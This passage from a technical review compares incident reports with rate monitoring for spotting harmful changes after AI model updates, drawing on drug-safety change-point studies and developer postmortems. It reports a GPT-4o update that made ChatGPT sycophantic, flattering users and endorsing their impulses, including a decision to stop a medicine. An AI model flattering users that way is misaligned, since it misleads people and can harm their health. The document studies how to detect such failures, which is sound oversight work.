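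The most direct comparison comes from Farquhar's 2026 study of 664,747 reports in Australia's national database, *Change-Point Detection Complements Disproportionality Analysis for Emerging Adverse Events in Established Drugs*. Farquhar tested three change-point methods against a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) recalculated each quarter from all reports to date. The test cases were 32 pairs of a drug and an adverse event on which the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) had acted, for example by changing a label or withdrawing the drug.

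PELT and a CUSUM used the share of each drug's reports that mentioned the event, while the third method, Bayesian online change-point detection, used the raw counts. After each quarter, the Bayesian method updated the probability of every possible length of time since the last change. It signalled a change when the most likely length dropped from at least three quarters to two or fewer. Farquhar grouped methods whose change dates were within two quarters of each other and took the median date of the largest group.

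Eight of the 32 pairs had too few Australian reports, and one drug had left the market before the record began. The other 23 gave these results:

| Pairs | Number | Change-point methods first | PRR first | Same quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established drug, new adverse event | 14 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Others, mostly new drugs | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 23 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Overall, the median difference was zero. For established drugs, the change-point methods signalled a median of 3.5 quarters earlier (95% interval 0 to 8). This fits the fainting example, where old reports dilute the PRR of an established drug but a new drug has no earlier level. Farquhar planned the comparison for established drugs in advance, and a Bayesian alternative to the PRR gave nearly the same result.

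The rules of the comparison may explain some of the lead. The PRR could not signal until a pair had three reports. The change-point methods needed ten, but Farquhar counted these over the whole record, including reports that arrived after the alarm. An alarm based on one or two reports could therefore count as a detection if those reports later proved to be the start of a trend.

The three methods often disagreed about the date of the change. The Bayesian method's date was within two quarters of PELT's for 48% of pairs and within two quarters of the CUSUM's for 52%. All three methods agreed on only 7 of the 23 pairs. Using shares instead of raw counts in the Bayesian method raised its agreement with PELT to 65% but lowered its agreement with the CUSUM to 39%.

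Agreement between methods did not make an alarm more reliable. In a larger set of cases with known answers, 12 of 14 alarms were correct when all three methods agreed, 25 of 27 when two did, and 73 of 79 when only one method found the date. An earlier version of the study claimed that agreement made alarms significantly less reliable. Farquhar could not reproduce that result and retracted it.

These high success rates would not hold in routine use, because most of the test cases were real adverse reactions. The methods raised false alarms for 10 of the 87 pairs with no known link, or about 11%. At that rate, a regulator that screened 10,000 pairs, of which 100 were real adverse reactions, would get more than 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

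Adding reports sped up detection more than changing the method did. When Farquhar added reports from the much larger US database, the methods signalled a median of eight quarters earlier than with Australian reports alone. The US reports alone gave the same date as the combined data for 27 of 31 pairs, so the gain came from the size of the US database, not from combining countries.

Farquhar also ran the Bayesian method as if the data were arriving in real time. It signalled for 21 of 22 pairs, and before the TGA acted for 18 of them. For the asthma drug montelukast and suicidal thoughts, it signalled 57 quarters, or more than 14 years, before the TGA acted. The TGA may have known about the possible link during that time and been waiting for better evidence, so the date on which a regulator acts is a poor measure of when a risk became known. Kefala (2026), in *Development of a European Union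 Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, instead dates when each adverse event was first recognised on European drug labels, which allows a fairer test of how early a method signals.

### What carries over to AI

A drug's formula normally stays the same while it is on sale. When reports of a new adverse event first appear after ten years, the usual explanations are that doctors have begun to notice it or that different patients are taking the drug. But an AI developer can replace the model without changing the product's name, so a new kind of failure may really begin on the day of an update. Medical devices are a closer comparison because, as Xu and colleagues note, manufacturers introduce newer versions of a device and its approved uses can change.

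An AI assistant with years of reports is therefore like an established drug, the case in which change-point methods did best. Reports about its earlier versions would dilute the PRR, as the old fainting reports did. Restarting the PRR at each update would prevent this, but only if the reports include the version. Even then, detecting a simultaneous rise in every kind of failure would require a measure of exposure.

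Drug sales can provide a rough estimate of the number of users. Izem and colleagues describe cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could destroy muscle tissue. The US had 385 reported non-fatal cases of this damage among an estimated 700,000 users, or about one in 1,800. The risk was 5 to 10 times that of similar drugs, a difference too large for errors in the estimated number of users to explain. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2001.

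Sales figures can also make a drug look safer than it is. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, recounts that in 2005 the head of France's drug agency called the risk of a serious lung disease from benfluorex very low, at about one case per 55 million boxes sold. But a patient may use many boxes, and doctors don't report every case. If each patient used 12 boxes a year and doctors reported one case in 20, the true rate would be about one case per 230,000 patients a year. Dividing voluntarily reported incidents by the number of chats with an AI assistant can likewise make the risk look too low.

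Publicity is a problem in both fields, and the medical studies suggest ways to recognise it. One is to check whether other kinds of report about the same product rose at the same time, as they apparently did for the HPV vaccine. Another is to look at who is reporting. In Korea, consumers submitted a larger share of the fainting and dizziness reports than of other reports about the vaccine. Plotting incidents by the date they happened, as Abraham and colleagues did for the vehicle incidents, also helps.

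Such checks need far more reports than AI databases have. The Australian database had more than 100 times as many reports as the AI Incident Database had submissions by mid-2026, but still too few to check a quarter of the cases in which the regulator had acted.

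## Incident reports and rate monitoring after model updates

The developer of an AI model has data that public databases lack on when the model changed, how many requests users made before and after, and which version answered each one. This is enough for a change-point model, but nobody seems to have published a study that fits one to a general-purpose AI model's incidents and measures time by use. Developers sometimes publish accounts of updates that went wrong, describing how they discovered the problem and how long it took. These accounts usually give enough detail to judge whether counting incidents per request would have revealed the problem sooner.

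### How developers learned of bad updates

| Change | Began | Share affected | Developer removed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: flattering version of GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | All GPT-4o users in ChatGPT by the next day | 28–29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 4–18 September 2025 | 30–44 |
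| Claude: stray foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | Not published | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude: fault in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not published | 4–12 September 2025 | 9–18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Most users, who kept the default | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour's pause | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
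| Claude Code: limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | Not published | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Users had been posting screenshots. One person wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so a flaw this widespread was likely to be noticed quickly.

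Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared the two versions on ratings, preferences and usage. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the ratings. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and ratings were a poor substitute because people often like being agreed with and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

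If the share of sycophantic replies had doubled from 5% to 10%, graders would have needed about 340 replies from each version to detect the change, as in the earlier medical example. Even a small trial could supply that many. Graders could therefore have found the problem before launch by measuring this rate, but only if someone had decided beforehand to count sycophantic replies.

The faults at Anthropic in 2025 were in the systems that run Claude, not in the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that one fault sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it much more common. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in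 the month. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, it announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had identified the causes.

Rough arithmetic shows why the early complaints were hard to interpret. Suppose a misrouted request is ten times as likely as any other to cause a complaint. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, complaints rise by 7%. If the daily number normally varies by 10% in either direction, a rise that small takes more than two weeks to stand out clearly. With 16% misrouted, complaints more than double, which is easy to notice.

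Measuring the rate of bad responses across all requests would not have helped much either. If 5% of ordinary responses and 20% of misrouted ones are bad, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only to 5.12%. Graders would need about 410,000 responses from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. But if the logs show which group of servers handled each request, graders need only about 60 responses from each group to have the same chance of detecting the fault.

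The fault that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions is a clearer case for rate monitoring, because a simple program can count those characters in every response without anyone reading users' conversations. The normal rate is presumably close to zero, so the rate would probably have jumped on the first day. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The fault in choosing the next word, which sometimes discarded the most likely word, produced nothing so easy to count. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4.

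Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three changes of spring 2026. The company deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, after its own tests showed only slightly worse results. Another change introduced a bug. When a user resumed a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it was doing things. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The third change, a limit on answer length, caused a 3% drop on one test, which Anthropic found only when it ran a broader set of tests.

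These changes began or ended on six dates in under seven weeks, and two of the dates were only three days apart. Each change affected a different slice of traffic, so together they looked like a vague decline. A change-point model fitted to all sessions together would probably have missed some of the dates or merged them.

Monitoring only resumed sessions would have been much more promising for the lost reasoning. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran out of their usage allowance early. The rate of reprocessing per request in resumed sessions should have jumped on 26 March. Engineers could not have learned from that jump that Claude was becoming forgetful, but they would have known when something changed and where to look.

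The limit on answer length took effect the day a new model, Opus 4.7, was released, so comparing that model's users before and after would not separate the effects of the two changes. Users of two older models received the same limit that day. A drop in quality for them would suggest that the limit was the cause, since their models had not changed.

User complaints also led OpenAI to measure how often ChatGPT used particular words. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The company would have had little reason to monitor either word in advance, but because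 it could count words in past conversations, it could measure the change once someone suggested which ones to count.

Breaking the rate down by type of user then led to the cause. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT received 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so their responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as everyone else's. OpenAI found that its training for this personality had rewarded such words. It retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and the rate fell. But training of GPT-5.5 had begun before anyone found the cause, and the rate rose again with that model.

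### Failure rates by model version

OpenAI has published rates of more serious failures for successive model versions. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compare the updated model mainly with the 15 August version. They count a response as a failure if it falls short of the company's guidelines.

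| Measure | Failures, August version | Failures, October version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, live conversations | Not published | Not published | 65% |
| Self-harm, over 1,000 hard test conversations | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Intent to self-harm, benchmark from live data | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Other mental health emergencies, live conversations | Not published | Not published | 65% |
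| Other mental health emergencies, over 1,000 hard test conversations | 73% | 8% | 89% |

The size and direction of the change depended on what OpenAI measured. In a sample of 630, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm from the newer model than from GPT-4o, but OpenAI's score for extremism worsened slightly, from 0.933 to 0.925.

Testing both versions on identical conversations leaves little doubt that the difference comes from the model. The 65% drop estimated from live conversations is harder to interpret, because OpenAI attributes it to both the improved model and other safeguards introduced over the same period. It may therefore be the sum of several smaller drops. Without weekly or monthly figures, we also can't tell whether the rate was already falling before 3 October.

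The absolute failure rates are less reliable than the reductions in those rates, because OpenAI built its tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the rates do not represent ordinary use.

Test results can also differ from live rates. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models in August 2026, a test with simulated users found a statistically significant decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's handling of self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. The simulated users were designed to be difficult, so the weakness may rarely matter in practice.

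The trial may also have been too small to detect it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a trial gave each version a million messages, each would receive about 500 such messages. If the old version responded badly to 9% of them, it would give 45 bad responses. The new version's share would have to rise to 14% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI handles enough messages to run a much larger trial, but it did not give the trial's size in its account. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy.

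Tests gave an early warning with the 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users. Infobae reports that this version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that the company published this on the day of the release. Answers to OpenAI's health questions were 12% shorter on average. Shorter answers contain fewer claims, so a smaller share of them should have at least one error. If the six measures are the same as in August, they include that share, so the increase is unlikely to be a side effect of length.

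### Comparing two versions at the same time

A staged rollout lets the developer compare live rates directly. Suppose the old version of an assistant has 12 incidents in 9 million conversations, while the new one has 6 in 1 million during the same week. If the versions are equally safe, each of the 18 incidents had a one in ten chance of happening on the new version, because it handled a tenth of the conversations. One would expect it to have 1.8 of them. The probability of 6 or more is

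P = the sum, for k from 6 to 18, of C(18, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(18 − k) ≈ 0.006

where C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents out of 18. Equal rates are therefore a poor explanation. The calculation doesn't require anyone to know the normal incident rate, which was the main difficulty with a CUSUM.

The estimated rate on the new version is 4.5 times that on the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13. Most of this uncertainty comes from the new version having only six incidents, so watching the old version for longer would barely narrow the interval. The figure of 0.006 applies only to a single test planned in advance. If the developer checks after every incident, it needs an always-valid test, which is stricter. If the gambler from the earlier explanation had spread the stake evenly over every possible share of incidents for the new version, they would now have $10 and would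 need $20 for an alarm. If the next incident happened on the new version, they would have $35, enough for an alarm.

Linked incidents weaken the evidence considerably. If the incidents came in bursts of three, for example because a few users kept repeating the same request, there were only two independent events on the new version and four on the old. If both versions had the same incident rate, the chance of two or more of the six events falling on the new version would be 0.11, which is too high to be alarming.

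Comparing the two versions over the same period is more reliable than comparing rates before and after an update, because most other changes affect both versions equally. Suppose newspapers report on unwanted purchases by AI assistants in the week of the rollout, and customers become twice as likely to complain. The recorded rate would double for both versions, so the ratio between the two rates would stay the same. But if the developer had switched everyone to the new version at once and compared that week with the one before, the update would seem to have doubled the rate. Holidays, price changes and a new type of customer can distort a before-and-after comparison in the same way. Comparing the versions over the same period can still mislead, but only if another influence differs between them, such as a new complaint button that comes with the update.

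This works only if users are assigned to the new version at random. Suppose it goes first to volunteers, who tend to be heavy users with ambitious requests. If their rate was already 6 per million on the old version, the counts would look the same as above even though the update had changed nothing. The GPT-6 Luna update mostly went to people on free and cheap plans, so comparing them with subscribers would partly measure differences between the two groups.

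If the developer cannot choose at random who gets the update, it can compare each group with its own past. If the volunteers had 5 incidents in the million conversations before the update and 6 in the million after it, while everyone else's rate stayed the same, there is little sign that the update changed the rate. This comparison assumes that the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the update, which is more plausible over two weeks than over a year.

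The faults in Claude accidentally created a comparison of this kind. At its peak, the misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's, both far below the share on Anthropic's own platform. The stray characters appeared only on Anthropic's platform. If quality had dropped on one platform and held steady on the others, that would have pointed to the servers rather than the model, although the three platforms' customers surely differ.

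Testing an update on a small trial group limits the damage it can do, but also how much the developer can learn. Anthropic first releases changes to small "canary" groups, which did not reveal the 2025 faults. Such groups can reveal common faults but are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a new version. At the old version's rate in the example, the trial group would average one incident every 75 days.

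For rare harms, the developer could release the update widely but leave a random tenth of users on the old version for a few months. Those users would have to wait for the improvements, which would be hard to justify if the update fixes a dangerous flaw.

### What reports and rates each do better

Following incident reports means reading what users, staff and journalists send in and investigating whatever looks serious. This overlaps with rate monitoring, since a company can also monitor the rate of complaints, but the two tend to work well in different situations.

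Reports are better than rate monitoring at finding problems that nobody expected. Complaints about flattery, forgetfulness and overfamiliarity reached the companies before they had a suitable way to measure these problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. A single report can also be enough to act on. If an assistant helps a user plan a suicide, the developer should not wait for a second case, or for the 18 expected incidents needed to confirm that the rate has doubled.

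Reports also reveal more about causes than rates do. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the faults of 2026. A rate shows only that something changed and roughly when, but that date can still be valuable. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change it had made to its servers that day, and says it had no clear way to link reports to its recent changes. Comparing an estimated change-point with a dated list of changes would have narrowed the search.

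Judging how large a change is requires rates. Complaints alone could not have shown that failures in live conversations about self-harm fell by 65%, or that a fix had worked, because people stop complaining for many reasons. Rates can also reveal problems that no individual notices, since a user who gets one wrong answer cannot tell that such answers have become twice as common.

Neither incident reports nor rate monitoring is always faster. Reports exposed the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days because it affected so many people so visibly. Reports took weeks to expose the misrouted requests. Monitoring the rate across all traffic would also have taken weeks, but monitoring it separately for each group of servers might have taken hours. Rate monitoring is fastest when failures are frequent and the company soon learns which outputs were wrong.

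*Automated Issue Assignment* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2020) describes a text classifier used at the software company of Turkey's largest private bank. Since January 2018, it has been sending about 350 problem reports a day, each to one of some 50 development teams. It chose the right team 83.1% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the clerks who did this before. When a report goes to the wrong team, someone has to reassign it, so the company learns of most errors.

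The researchers realised only after deploying the system that they needed to know when its accuracy was falling. They built a change-point detector that works as new results arrive. The changes it found matched known events, although a busy company has so many events that some matches could be coincidence. The method suits this system well because a test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm would need less than three days of data on average to detect a rise in the share of errors from 17% to 22%. Errors can increase even if the model does not change. The number of teams ranged from 47 to 57, and a classifier trained on last year's teams will make more mistakes as they are reorganised.

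Incident reports are easy to collect but take a lot of time to read, and most contain nothing new. To monitor rates, the company has to define each kind of incident, build a detector for it and have people check the detector, which is a lot of work for every additional kind. Both methods can conflict with privacy. Anthropic limits when its engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, and this slowed its investigation in 2025. Automatic counts require less access to conversations once someone has checked that they count the right thing.

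The choice of method often depends on what data the analyst can access. Outsiders can read public complaints, but they rarely know the exposure, and sometimes not even the date of the update. OpenAI, for example, did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A business that builds its product on another company's model can calculate an incident rate from its own logs, but it may have to search for the date on which its supplier changed something.

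Incident reports are therefore most useful for severe, unforeseen or conspicuous problems, while rate monitoring is most useful for known kinds of failure that are frequent enough to count and affect people who may not notice them. A company that has to choose which to do first should probably choose reports, because it will learn from them which rates are worth measuring.

### When detection changes along with the model

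Developers often improve their monitoring at the same time as they update a model. Suppose an assistant makes unauthorised purchases in 20 of every million conversations, both before and after an update. The old detector caught 30% of them, so the company recorded 6 per million. The new one catches 60%, so the recorded rate doubles to 12 per million even though the true rate has not changed.

Detection is especially sensitive to errors when events are rare. Suppose 5 messages in 10,000 involve suicidal thoughts, and a detector recognises 4 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. It flags 14 messages in total, 10 of them wrongly. If a new version of the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of the other messages, the total rises to 24, an apparent increase of 71% in distressed messages. OpenAI describes this trade-off between missing cases and flagging too many, and warns that its future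 figures may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will keep changing.

The simplest remedy is to run the new detector on stored conversations from before the update, so that the same detector covers both periods. If the company cannot store enough conversations, it can run both detectors on a fixed audit sample, a set of conversations that trained reviewers have already labelled. Suppose the sample contains 100 unauthorised purchases, of which the old detector finds 30 and the new one finds 60. If the recorded rate rose from 6 to 12 per million after the update, dividing each rate by the share found gives 6/0.3 = 20 and 12/0.6 = 20 per million, so the true rate has not changed.

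The correction adds uncertainty. Even if the new detector finds everything the old one did, a sample of this size only narrows the improvement in detection to between 1.6-fold and 2.6-fold. A real 20% change in the incident rate would therefore be indistinguishable from error in the correction.

If the company builds the sample from incidents that the old detector found, the old detector will appear perfect. The company therefore needs an independent source, but a random sample would have to include 5 million conversations to contain 100 purchases of this kind. A practical compromise is to apply a crude filter first. If the filter passes one conversation in a thousand and misses almost no real cases, reviewers have to read 5,000 conversations to find the 100.

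An old sample can become unrepresentative because a new model may fail in ways the old one never did. The developer should also have reviewers check a fresh random sample from each version, passed through the same crude filter and labelled under the same rules. The old sample shows whether the detector has changed, and the fresh ones show whether it works equally well on both versions. If the developer uses the same detector for both versions during a staged rollout, changes in the detector no longer affect the comparison.

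### Records to keep

Few of these comparisons are possible unless the company starts recording the right things before an update.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions, safeguards and server group for each request | The analyst cannot compare versions or isolate a fault that affects 0.8% of requests |
| Exposure for each version, platform and type of task | There are counts but no rates |
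| Severity, on a fixed scale | A version with fewer but worse incidents looks safer |
| How the company found the incident, and with which version of the detector | Better detection looks like a higher incident rate |
| When the incident happened and when the company found it | The newest version looks too safe because reports about it are still to come |
| The underlying fault, once known | One bug that recurs 1,000 times looks like 1,000 independent failures |

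In their proposed guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues ask organisations to log the model version and configuration, keep a time-stamped record of every update and safeguard change, and record how many people an incident affected, how often it occurred, how long it lasted and how serious it was. Their template for reports to an outside body has fields for when the incident began, when someone detected it and when it ended, and for whether each date is known, estimated or unknown. It has no field for exposure or detection method, so a regulator with a complete set of these reports still could not calculate a rate. The guidelines don't specify whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, but a company that records every failure and the fault behind it can count either way.

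The guidelines also recommend recalibrating alert thresholds and baselines regularly and after model updates or changes to safety filters. This is sound advice, because a threshold designed for the old version can produce constant false alarms on the new one, or no alarms at all. But a company that recalibrates too soon can hide the change it is looking for. Suppose the booking assistant's rise from 4 to 8 incidents per million came with an update. If the travel company had used the five blocks after the update to estimate a new baseline, it would have set the baseline at 8, and the CUSUM would have treated the doubled rate as normal. The company should first test the new version against the old baseline, and reset the threshold only after deciding to accept the new rate.

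A series of small increases can escape notice if a company compares each version only with the one before. Suppose every monthly update raises the incident rate by 10%. Detecting one such increase takes about 1,400 expected incidents, so the company would probably miss every increase, and after a year the rate would have tripled. Detecting a tripling from the rate a year earlier takes only about five expected incidents. The company should therefore keep an old baseline alongside the current one. Comparisons with the two baselines can have opposite results. GPT-6 Luna, for example, made more factual errors after the October update than before it, but fewer than the August model.
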